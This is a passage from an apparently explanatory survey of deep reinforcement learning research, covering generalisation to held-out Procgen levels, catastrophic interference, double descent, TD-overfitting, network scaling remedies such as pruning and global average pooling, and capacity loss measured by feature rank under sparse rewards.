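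Much of the level-specific part cancels in the subtraction. In the Ninja example, wasting one step lowers the expected return by about 0.01 in either level, although the two levels' values differ by 0.25. Lyle and colleagues found that networks distilled on advantages had a much lower update rank than those distilled on action values, which also suggests that advantages are smoother.

Raileanu and Fergus call this method DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic). A second version, IDAAC, adds another network that tries to tell which of two observations came first in an episode, using only the policy network's features. The policy network learns to make this impossible, which discourages it from encoding the number of steps left. The table gives average scores over the 16 Procgen games after training on 200 levels, with PPO set to 100:

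| Method | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UCB-DrAC (data augmentation) | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG (phasic policy gradient) | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG alternates ordinary policy updates with phases that transfer value information into the policy network. It had the highest average score on training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC scored higher on held-out levels. Results varied widely between games. In BigFish, IDAAC raised the held-out return from 3.7 to 18.5. In Maze, the gap between training and held-out returns shrank mainly because IDAAC lowered the training return from 9.1 to 6.4, while the held-out return stayed almost unchanged at 5.6.

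On most games, DAAC also beat a version with separate networks in which the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, and a single network that predicted both, so separating the networks and predicting advantages both seemed to help. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed the benefit of separation but found that predicting advantages made no noticeable difference. They also measured how much information the learned features contained about which level the agent was in. Compared with a shared PPO network, separation reduced this information by 20% in the policy network and increased it by 35% in the value network. Separate networks also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so the gain didn't come from size.

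Garcin and colleagues also found that the separate policy network contained 37% more information about values than the shared network, which complicates the original explanation. They attribute this to the agent's experience, since the value network still influences which states the policy visits. They also found that PPG benefits from transferring value information when it uses large and varied batches. Value information can therefore help the policy if it applies across levels.

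Information about the level can help the value network. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two environments that look identical at the moment of choice. In the easy one, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0.9. In the hard one, they earn 0.2 and 0. As the policy improves, a value estimate that can't distinguish the environments settles near the average of 0.6. The wrong action in the easy environment then looks 0.3 better than expected, so individual updates reinforce it. The right action in the hard environment looks 0.4 worse than expected, so individual updates discourage it.

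As a remedy, Liu and colleagues gave the value network the number of the training level and withheld it from the policy. With 200 training levels in each Procgen game, this raised the average return on held-out levels by 21.2% or 40.8%, depending on how the network used the number. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, the same change raised the held-out return from 90.7 to 155.6 or 190.4. Making the ordinary value network five times larger didn't reproduce the gain. When they gave the policy the level number too, both training and held-out returns collapsed.

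### When sharing does harm

More sharing between states can also do harm, when learning about one part of a game damages what the network has learned about another. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. Its main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with few rewards. An agent based on Rainbow, with an added bonus for exploration, got stuck at a score of 6,600. When the researchers started a second agent with its own network from that position, it reached scores of up to 14,500.

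The first agent's stored experience already included states beyond the point where it got stuck, so a failure to discover them can't explain the plateau. Training it for longer didn't get it any further, and neither did giving it a network as large as the two agents' networks combined. Fedus and colleagues conclude that learning about the later rooms damaged the behaviour needed to reach them. The two agents had separate networks, so neither could overwrite what the other had learned.

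They repeated the experiment across the Atari games, starting the second agent from the point where the first had reached its highest score:

| Change | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Second Rainbow agent, one starting state | 25.0% |
| Second Rainbow agent, several starting states | 11.9% |
| One Rainbow agent, twice the training | 3.3% |
| One Rainbow agent, twice the network size | 7.4% |

The paper gives the last figure in its main text, but an appendix reports no median gain from doubling the network. Either way, a larger network helped less than separate networks did. Part of the 25% may come from the second agent having an easier task, since it always starts in the same favourable position. The smaller gain with several starting states is consistent with that. For DQN, the median improvement from restarting was 17%.

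To observe the damage more directly, the researchers divided games into segments by score. They trained a network on one segment, with its targets held fixed, and measured the TD errors in the others. In Pong, training on any segment generally reduced the errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. In Breakout, training on later segments did more damage to earlier ones than the reverse.

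These results are compatible with the weak generalisation that Bengio and colleagues measured, because their study compared states within 30 steps of each other, whereas Fedus and colleagues compared whole segments of a game. A network can generalise too little between neighbouring states and still disrupt its predictions for distant ones.

Weak sharing can also keep TD learning stable. Lyle and colleagues simulated a circle of 50 states in which the agent always moves to the next state. They updated the values of 40 states directly, so the other ten could change only through sharing. When each update affected only very close states, learning was stable, but the values of the other ten stayed near zero. When updates spread widely, Monte Carlo learning predicted those ten values better, but TD learning with $\gamma = 0.99$ diverged because errors in the ten states fed back into the targets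 for the others.

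## What changes when the network gets larger

In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, the larger convolutional networks generalised at least as well as the smaller ones, despite the old worry that a network large enough to fit each visited state separately will behave like a lookup table. In many other experiments, agents with larger networks scored worse even in the environment they had trained in, which memorisation can't explain.

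### As many parameters as visited states

In supervised learning, test error sometimes rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows further, a pattern called double descent. Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, found the same pattern in a simplified form of TD learning. The effect depended on the ratio $N/m$ of trainable weights ($N$) to distinct states in the training data ($m$).

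Their network has one hidden layer, whose weights keep their random starting values. Training changes only the $N$ output weights $\theta$, so the value estimate is $V_\theta(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ holds the outputs of the hidden units. The policy stays fixed. The researchers used least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) to calculate the end point of TD learning directly instead of running it step by step.

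They measured the mean squared Bellman error, which is the average squared mismatch between the estimate for a state and the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$\text{MSBE}(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\,\Big[\bar r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\,V_\theta(s') - V_\theta(s)\Big]^2$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ in the long run, $\bar r(s)$ is the expected reward there, and $P(s'|s)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. This true error covers every state. The training error covers only the $n$ transitions in the data:

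$$\widehat{\text{MSBE}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_i + \gamma V_\theta(s'_i) - V_\theta(s_i)\big]^2$$

One of their examples is Taxi, a small grid world in which a driver picks up and delivers passengers. Under the policy they used, the driver could reach 356 states, and a run of 5,000 transitions visited 310 of them. As $N$ increased, the true error peaked near $N = 310$, then fell. This peak did not appear in the training error, which was already close to its minimum at $N = 310$ and hardly changed after that.

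A small invented example shows where such a peak comes from. Set $\gamma = 0$, so that a state's value is just its reward. The agent has visited two states, with rewards of 1 and 0. The first feature is 1 in both states, the second is 1 and 1.1, and the third is 1 and −1. An unvisited state has the features 1, 0.5 and 0. The table gives the best-fitting weights, or the smallest ones where several sets fit equally well:

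| Features used | Weights | Training error | Estimate for the unvisited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 11, −10 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 2, with a penalty on large weights | 0.48, 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.24, 0.51 | 0 | 0.37 |

With two weights and two states, only one solution fits exactly. It needs very large weights because the two states have almost the same features, and those weights give an absurd estimate for another state. Adding a third feature, and so a third weight, allows many exact solutions, including one with small weights.

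The penalty in the third row is L2 regularisation. In Taxi, a strong enough penalty also removed the peak. Visiting every state removed it too. In an artificial environment with 500 states, the peak was clear when the data covered 86% of the states, smaller at 99.8%, and absent at 100%. The discount factor made little difference, even at $\gamma = 0$, where TD learning becomes ordinary supervised learning, so the peak doesn't depend on bootstrapping.

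The agent has visited none of the states in a held-out level, so the second remedy can't be used there. It is also unclear how to apply the ratio to a deep network, which learns its features as well as its output weights. The IMPALA network that Song and colleagues tested has 622,000 parameters, and a standard Procgen run lasts 25 million steps, so if most frames differ, $N/m$ is far below 1. Double descent may not occur in such agents. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), theory no longer predicts it in supervised learning when training uses stochastic gradient descent and stops early, and studies of large language and vision models generally don't find it.

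Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported preliminary evidence of double descent in a complete agent. They trained an actor-critic on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes to avoid, using five networks that ranged from one hidden layer of 64 units to three of 128. They ran each network 15 times and tracked the entropy of the policy:

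$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

Entropy is high when the agent acts at random and zero when it always picks the same action in a given state. In the small networks it fell almost to zero within 2,000 episodes, but in the largest it stayed high for much longer. In the network with three layers of 64 units, it rose again around episode 3,500 before its final fall. The researchers interpret the late decline as a second descent towards policies that generalise better.

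Entropy doesn't measure generalisation, however. In the ten-maze example, the agent that plays back stored moves and the agent that follows the goal rule could both have zero entropy. The curves also track training time and contain no held-out returns. Veselý and colleagues leave tests in new environments to future work, so the claim that double descent improves an agent's generalisation is still untested.

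### Overfitting to poor targets

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) measured the TD error of TD-trained value networks on both their training data and a held-out set of transitions from the same distribution. The agents controlled simulated robots and stored their experience in a replay buffer, and each update used a random batch of transitions from that buffer. The researchers varied the width of the value network from 256 to 4,096 units and the batch size from 4 to 4,096.

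In a task where a humanoid robot has to crawl, wider networks had lower TD errors on both training and held-out data. Larger batches, which give a less noisy gradient, generally lowered the training error. But in networks 256 or 512 units wide, they often stopped reducing the held-out error or even increased it, an effect Fu and colleagues call TD-overfitting. Wider networks could use larger batches before TD-overfitting began.

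Fu and colleagues stress that TD-overfitting is driven by limited capacity together with moving targets, "not by memorization of values on the training set". Training error falls while held-out error rises, which resembles memorisation, but memorisation should have affected the wide networks most, and they were the least affected.

They explain that a small network has to use the same features for many different states, so fitting one batch also shifts its estimates for other states. The slowly changing copy of the network then picks up these shifted estimates, which become the new targets. A large batch makes the network fit bad targets more closely than the noisy updates from a small batch do. A wide network can change its estimates for some states with less effect on the rest. Similar feedback between estimates and targets made TD learning diverge in Lyle and colleagues' simulated circle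 of states.

To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues trained a second network alongside the main one. This passive critic learned by ordinary regression to match the main network's targets and had no influence on the main network. They varied the two widths separately:

| Main network, which produces the targets | Passive critic | Held-out error of the passive critic |
|---|---|---|
| 512 units wide | 2,048 units wide | Stayed high, and could rise during training |
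| 2,048 units wide | 512 or 1,024 units wide | Fell during training |

Small networks do worse mainly because their targets are poor. A wide passive critic trained on a narrow network's targets helped only slightly, whereas it should have solved the problem if small networks simply had trouble fitting their targets. Passive critics smaller than the main network did underfit, but this mattered less than target quality.

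The held-out transitions come from the same environment as the training data, so the experiment concerns generalisation between states, not between levels. It also affects how to compare networks of different sizes. Fu and colleagues model the largest batch that avoids TD-overfitting as

$$\tilde B(\sigma, N) \approx \frac{a_B}{\sigma^{\alpha_B}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + b_B N^{-\beta_B}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the number of updates per environment step, $N$ is now the size of the network, and the other constants are positive and fitted to the data. The batch can grow with the network, but only up to the limit $a_B/\sigma^{\alpha_B}$. With eight updates per step, the best batch size varied about 40-fold between the smallest and largest networks. Performance was fairly tolerant of errors, but batches 8 to 16 times too small still needed 52% more data on average to reach the same return. An experiment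 that compares several network sizes at a single batch size may therefore favour one of them.

### Why plain networks got worse as they grew

Fu and colleagues used networks designed to remain stable at large sizes. Researchers had repeatedly found that bigger networks didn't help without such designs. Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021), in *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributed this mostly to unstable training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that trains on stored experience and encourages some randomness in the policy. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, the agent's return fell when they enlarged a plain network of stacked layers from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters.

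In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues looked at what goes wrong inside such agents. They tried three designs for the value network on tasks in which a simulated dog has to stand, walk, trot or run, and left the rest of the learning method unchanged:

| Value network | Final return | Average value estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BroNet | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
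| Residual network with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain network | 167.0 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

The reward in these tasks is at most 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 no state can be worth more than 100. The plain network's average value estimate was more than a thousand times that limit. An agent with estimates this inflated fails in its own training environment, so its failure is not a problem of generalising to new levels.

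BroNet is a residual network, so each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Layer normalisation after every dense layer keeps the outputs on a common scale. The full method, BRO, also shrinks the weights slightly at each update, periodically resets all parameters, and explores optimistically. With these measures, returns rose as the value network grew from 0.55 million to about 5 million parameters, then stayed roughly level up to 26 million. The largest network with one update per step achieved higher returns than a small one with 15 updates per step, and took a third of the time.

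SimBa uses similar parts. It rescales each input by its running mean and variance, passes it through blocks of the form

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{MLP}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\big)$$

and normalises the result again before the output. The MLP here is a small network of two dense layers. With SimBa in place of the plain network, SAC kept improving up to 17 million parameters. Lee and colleagues changed only the architecture, whereas Nauman and colleagues found that BroNet performed poorly in ordinary SAC without the other parts of BRO. The two studies therefore disagree about how much the architecture can do by itself.

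Lee and colleagues attribute SimBa's success to a preference for simple functions. They measured the complexity of a function $f$ as its average frequency:

$$c(f) = \frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\,k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

A function's complexity is the average of its frequencies, weighted by the strength $\tilde f(k)$ of each frequency $k$. If 90% of the strength is at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 10, the complexity is 1.9. If the strength is split equally between the two, the complexity is 5.5 and the output changes more abruptly as the input changes. Across the four architectures compared, those that produced simpler functions before training also gained more from extra parameters. On hard tasks with humanoids and dogs, adding residual connections to a plain network raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation raised it by 150, and all the components together raised it by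 550.

The correlation doesn't show that simplicity causes the gain. Lee and colleagues measured it in untrained networks with two-dimensional inputs, and the same components also keep activations from growing too large. The dog experiments suggest that this stability alone may explain much of the gain.

Both groups found little benefit from enlarging the policy network, and in BRO, doing so sometimes hurt performance. This fits the passive-critic result. Extra capacity in the value network improves the targets for all later learning, and the policy network doesn't produce value estimates.

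### Starting large and removing weights

A different remedy is to start with a wide network and remove most of its weights during training. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, repeatedly set the smallest weights to zero according to the schedule

$$s_t = s_F\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{t - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\Big)^3\right)$$

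where $s_t$ is the share of weights removed by time $t$ and $s_F$ is the final share, usually 95%. Pruning started at $t_0$, a fifth of the way through training, and stopped at $t_1$, four-fifths of the way through. This removes most of the weights early. After 35% of training, 55% of the weights are gone, and after half of training, 83%.

DQN and Rainbow agents with IMPALA networks, trained on 15 Atari games, scored steadily lower as the network was widened without pruning. With pruning, scores rose steadily with width and ended about 60% (DQN) and 50% (Rainbow) above those of the ordinary network. Tripling the width of a convolutional layer multiplies its weights by up to nine, so keeping 5% of them leaves less than half the number it had before widening. The pruned network started larger than the ordinary one and finished smaller, so its final parameter count does little to explain why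 it did better.

The benefit of pruning depended on the network and the algorithm. With the older three-layer network, DQN gained from extra width even without pruning, and pruning added little. With SAC, pruning clearly helped in two of five robot tasks. Pruning didn't help agents limited to 100,000 steps of play.

*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents with dense networks got worse when the network was more than twice the standard width or deeper than standard, and that large sparse networks outperformed smaller dense ones with the same number of parameters. Agents with a different training objective, however, have used about 1,000 layers. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other remedies that have worked, including layers that divide the work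 between several sub-networks and value estimates trained by classification instead of regression.

### Flattening and pooling

Several of these remedies may work for the same reason. A network that plays from images consists mainly of a convolutional encoder followed by one or more dense layers that turn the encoder's output into values or actions. The encoder outputs $C$ feature maps, each an $H \times W$ grid of numbers showing where a feature appears. The usual way to connect the two parts is flattening, which puts all $H \times W \times C$ numbers into one list and gives each number its own weight to every unit in the first dense layer.

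In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) identified the connection into the first dense layer as the main reason large networks fail on Atari. When they enlarged every layer of a Rainbow agent's network fourfold, its score fell. When they instead enlarged only the first dense layer, to reach the same total number of parameters, the score fell by almost as much. Pruning only this connection also worked better than pruning the whole network.

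Their remedy is global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean:

$$g^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F^c_{ij}$$

The dense layer then receives only $C$ numbers. With pooling, performance improved across network sizes, including on the full set of 60 Atari games.

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) reports finding the same weak point by accident. A programming mistake caused the pruning code to shrink only the dense layer after flattening, and the agent still performed well with almost nothing left of that layer. In the standard IMPALA network for Procgen, this layer held 84% of the 626,256 parameters. The Impoola network adds average pooling, which at twice the standard width reduces the parameter count from 1,441,680 to 409,488.

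Flattening also forces the network to learn about the same object separately in each position, as the fully connected networks had to in Zhang and colleagues' mazes. Pooling gives roughly the same output wherever the object is. The agent can still respond to objects' relative positions, because each unit at the end of the encoder covers a large part of the image. In BigFish, shifting the characters across a fixed background greatly changed the IMPALA agent's action probabilities but changed the Impoola agent's much less.

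In the standard Procgen test with 200 training levels, the widest Impoola network scored 17% higher on held-out levels than the widest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. At twice the standard width, the two scored almost the same on training levels, so most of Impoola's advantage at that width was in generalisation. The exceptions were games such as CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the character. In these games, IMPALA did better early in training, perhaps because fixed positions on the screen are meaningful, but it lost this advantage in the harder versions. Pruning did not improve on plain IMPALA here. Trumpp and colleagues suggest this is because the method was designed for value-based agents, whereas these used PPO, and because the training runs were short.

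### Wider networks and sharper images

Flattening makes the size of the network depend on the size of the image. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, studied this with a version of Procgen that shows the same scenes at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. IMPALA's encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight. At twice the standard width, the connection to a dense layer of 256 units has the following number of weights:

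| Image | Encoder output | Weights with flattening | Weights with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 × 8 × 64 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 |
| 112 × 112 | 14 × 14 × 64 | 3,211,264 | 16,384 |

The researchers trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, using networks two, three and four times the standard width, and reported the benchmark's usual normalised scores. Impoola's best held-out score was 0.674, at four times the standard width and the highest resolution. IMPALA's best was 0.527, at the same width and 80 by 80 pixels. The paper highlights this 28% advantage.

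The 28% advantage combines the effects of pooling and resolution. Impoola's best score was about 18% above its score at double width and the usual 64 by 64 pixels, so that lower score was about 0.57. Impoola already beat IMPALA's best result at that setting, and the rest of its advantage came from further increases in width or resolution.

Most agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels, so nearly all the differences appeared on held-out levels. For IMPALA at double width, raising the image resolution slightly improved the training score but lowered the held-out score. Impoola's held-out score rose with resolution at every width. The largest gains came in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot, while CoinRun changed little. In the harder versions of the games, where agents were further from a perfect training score, both networks benefited from higher resolution.

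Besides pooling, adding a fourth convolutional block or shrinking the dense layer also let IMPALA improve as resolution increased. The fourth block halves each side of the encoder's output again, and both changes reduce the number of weights after flattening.

The researchers also counted dormant neurons, which are units whose output stays close to zero. Like feature rank, this is a rough measure of how much of a network is in use. In the easy games, IMPALA's share of dormant neurons rose with resolution, so a smaller share of the larger network was in use. In the hard games, where IMPALA gained from higher resolution, the share of dormant neurons fell slightly. Impoola had fewer dormant neurons in both cases.

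Sokar and Castro found most dormant neurons in the dense layers of their Atari agents, whereas the Procgen agents had particularly many in the early convolutional layers. The two studies used different algorithms and games. Neither shows whether dormant neurons cause poor performance or whether both result from the same underlying problem.

### When extra size helps in new levels

A larger network doesn't improve training or held-out return if the added size makes TD learning unstable or if most of the new weights are where the agent can't use them. This happened with the plain value networks in robot control and the flattened ones on Atari. Low training return distinguishes this problem from overfitting, with which it is easily confused.

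A larger network raises the training return but not the test return when the new weights mainly help it tell training levels apart. The clearest case is the mazes with random rewards. With true rewards, the IMPALA network had a milder form of the problem when higher-resolution input images enlarged its dense layer.

A larger network raises held-out return when training is stable and what the network learns applies to many levels. Wider Impoola networks had higher held-out returns with only 200 training levels, and so did larger IMPALA networks in CoinRun with 500. The main tests of BRO, SimBa and pruning on Atari used the training environments, so they aren't yet evidence of higher held-out returns. They show that a larger network can learn a task better, which is necessary for good held-out returns but doesn't guarantee them.

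The best size also depends on how much computation is available. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained actor-critic agents in StarPilot and in Craftax, a survival game with generated worlds, and tested them on 1,024 instances reserved for evaluation. For a fixed amount of computation, a larger network has to learn from fewer frames. They measured size $M$ as the computation per frame and found that the best size grew with total computation $C$ approximately as

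$$M^* \propto C^{0.44} \text{ in StarPilot}, \qquad M^* \propto C^{0.43} \text{ in Craftax}$$

With ten times as much computation, the best choice is a network about 2.7 times as large, trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. The researchers used the formula to choose a network for a much larger run, and the agent scored 54.0% in Craftax, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier result. It also trained on 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion, so network size accounts for only part of the improvement.

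In Craftax, the trend reversed over one range of computation. The larger of two networks was ahead at $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, behind at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and ahead again at $10^{15}$. In the middle of this range, agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies, a skill they had learned earlier. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents needed no extra capacity because they were replacing one skill with another, while the smaller network benefited from training on more frames. The agents' success rates at the two skills fit this explanation. Comparing two network sizes at a single training budget can therefore mislead about which is better.

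## How sparse rewards can leave a network unable to learn

Lyle and colleagues found that capacity loss, the decline in a network's ability to fit new targets, is especially harmful in games with sparse rewards. An agent may play such a game for a very long time before it earns a reward, and a network that has spent millions of frames learning to predict zero may barely respond when one arrives.

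### How predicting zero wears features away

The features of a state $x$, written $\phi(x)$, are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. A final layer of weights $w$ turns them into a value estimate:

$$V(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$$

While every reward is zero, the TD target for a state is $\gamma$ times the network's estimate for the next state. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and every estimate starts at 0.5, the first targets are 0.495. The targets fall another 1% each time the network reaches them and the slower copy catches up, so after 500 rounds they are about 0.003. These predictions are correct, because every state has a value of zero for an agent that never earns a reward. But later learning depends on how the network comes to output zero.

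It can do so by shrinking the weights $w$, the features, or both. Lyle and colleagues analyse the features in an appendix. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row of features for each state, $P^\pi$ the matrix of transition probabilities and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Without rewards, and with very small steps, TD learning changes the features at the rate

$$\partial_t \Phi = -\alpha\,(I - \gamma P^\pi)\,\Phi\, w w^\top$$

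The factor $ww^\top$ confines the change to one direction, that of the output weights, so features in other directions survive. Some agents have many outputs, though. QR-DQN, a variant of DQN, predicts many points of the distribution of returns instead of only the average, and in a game without rewards each of these outputs has to learn zero. Outputs with different weights shrink the features in different directions. With infinitely many outputs whose random weights stay fixed, and suitable scaling, the features follow

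$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P^\pi)}\,\Phi_0$$

which tends to zero in every state.

Differences between neighbouring states disappear first. Take the agent that alternates between states A and B, this time without any reward, and a feature that starts at 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B:

| Time $t$ | Average of A and B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
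| 500 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At $t = 2$ the feature is almost the same in both states, although its average has fallen by only 2%. In a larger environment, features that change gradually along the agent's path shrink more slowly.

When a reward produces a TD error of $\delta$, a gradient step on $w$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the estimate for $x$ by $\eta\,\delta\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$. If the features have shrunk to a thousandth of their original size, this change is a millionth of what it would have been. Optimisers that rescale small gradients, such as Adam, reduce this effect. The network could also rebuild its features, but ReLU units can prevent that. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and then no gradient reaches its incoming weights. Features that are close to zero can fall into this range and stay there. Lyle and colleagues think this happened to their QR-DQN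 agents in Montezuma's Revenge.

The theorem suggests that agents with many outputs should be harmed most when rewards are sparse. It doesn't prove that real agents must lose their features, because real networks take larger steps, adjust their output weights and have a limited number of outputs.

### Refitting networks to random targets

Lyle and colleagues measure target-fitting capacity by the error $C$ that remains after a fixed number of updates on new targets. These targets should be independent of the network's current outputs, because in a game without rewards, a network that could only output zero would fit its own TD targets perfectly.

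To test whether changing targets can cause capacity loss without any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with 30 successive sets of targets. In each round, a new random network computed the target number for every image, and training continued from where the previous round ended. The researchers also tried targets so irregular that the network had to memorise a number for each image, and labels that marked only the digits below a threshold. The threshold started at zero, so every label in the first round was zero.

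Small networks lost capacity in all three versions, while the largest ones gained it. Some of the larger networks kept their capacity on easy targets but lost it on harder ones, so the network size needed depends on the task. In the thesis, Lyle adds that the loss was greatest in small networks with ReLU units. The network had time to converge in each round of these tests, whereas an agent's targets move before its network can converge.

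Lyle and colleagues took saved networks from DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow agents on five Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and trained them to fit random targets. In most games, networks saved later in training were modestly worse at this on average. The size of the decline is hard to interpret because it depends on the number of updates, which is 50,000 in the main text but 10,000 in the appendix. The decline also appeared in games with frequent rewards, so sparse rewards are not its only cause.

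### Feature rank in Montezuma's Revenge and Pong

Feature rank, the cheaper proxy for capacity, shows how easily the final layer alone can tell states apart. For $n$ sampled states, let $\Phi_n$ be the matrix with one row of features per state. The estimated feature rank is the number of singular values above a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\rho_n = \Big|\Big\{\sigma \in \mathrm{SVD}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\Phi_n\Big) : \sigma > \varepsilon\Big\}\Big|$$

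Here is a small example with four states and three features:

$$\Phi_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

No two columns are nonzero in the same row, so the singular values are simply the lengths of the columns divided by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The lengths are 2.83, 2 and 2, which gives singular values of 1.41, 1 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the feature rank is 3. It is lower than the number of states because the first two states have identical features, and no choice of $w$ can give them different values. Shrinking the features has these effects:

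| Features | Singular values | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Second and third columns 1,000 times smaller | 1.41, 0.001, 0.001 | 1 |
| All columns 1,000 times smaller | 0.0014, 0.001, 0.001 | 0 |

Lyle and colleagues compared Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, with Pong, where either side scores regularly. They trained three kinds of agent, with three runs of each: double DQN, which corrects some of DQN's overestimates; QR-DQN; and double DQN trained to also predict random, made-up rewards. Feature rank was higher in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, it declined for several agents, most sharply for QR-DQN, as the theorem suggests. Predicting the made-up rewards kept the rank higher in this game and improved the score. In more complex games with frequent rewards, such as Seaquest, the same extra task could hurt performance.

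The two measures of capacity give different results in games with frequent rewards. Agents in those games became worse at fitting random targets, but their feature rank showed no consistent downward trend. Lyle conjectures that feature rank is a better measure of which functions a network learns easily than of its capacity in general, though it can detect a severe collapse with little computation.

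In one run on an altered version of Pong, the agent got a reward for scoring but no penalty for losing a point. It didn't score during its initial random play, and its features collapsed. After several million frames the feature rank rose sharply, and the agent solved the game shortly afterwards. Similarly, among the Atari games where Rainbow fell short of human scores, agents with low feature rank mostly scored less than half the human average, while those with high rank tended to do better.

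Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough feature rank appears to be necessary for learning progress but not sufficient. An agent with a high rank can still fail because it explores badly, can't work out which actions earned a reward, or has an unsuitable optimiser. They base the claim that rank is necessary on the agents they trained, where no agent whose rank had collapsed improved until its rank recovered. Something else could have caused both the recovery and the progress.

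### Keeping the initial features active

Preventing the collapse is a more direct test. Lyle and colleagues did this with InFeR (initial feature regularisation), which adds $k$ extra linear outputs $g_i$ to the last hidden layer. The network has to keep these outputs at a multiple $\beta$ of the values they had under its initial parameters $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InFeR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{B}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right]$$

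The states $x$ come from the replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$. With $\beta = 100$, an extra output that was 0.02 for some state at the start is trained towards 2 for that state. If the features shrink to zero, so do these outputs, and the loss becomes large. The researchers used ten extra outputs and added this loss to the usual TD loss with a weight of 0.1.

On 57 Atari games, InFeR improved Rainbow's performance overall. The gains came mainly in games where Rainbow did much worse than humans, and were especially large in Montezuma's Revenge. An ordinary double DQN agent earned no reward in that game throughout training. With InFeR, double DQN overtook standard Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, although it explored only by taking occasional random actions.

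InFeR slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage and sometimes removed or reversed it, which suggests that preserving the old features had left too little room for new ones. To test whether agents simply benefited from having random features available, the researchers gave the final layer the outputs of a separate random network. Performance stayed close to that of ordinary Rainbow, so InFeR seems to work by changing how the whole network learns.

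### Losing features when rewards are frequent

Sparse rewards aren't the only route to a low rank. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that large value networks trained by TD learning come to behave like small ones. They measured this with an effective rank, the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the total:

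$$\text{effective rank} = \min\{k : \sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k \ge 0.99\,(\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d)\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. For the three cases in the table above, the effective rank is 3, 1 and 3. The effective rank doesn't detect the shrinkage in the last case because shrinking every feature equally leaves the proportions between the singular values unchanged, which is why Lyle and colleagues didn't normalise their measure.

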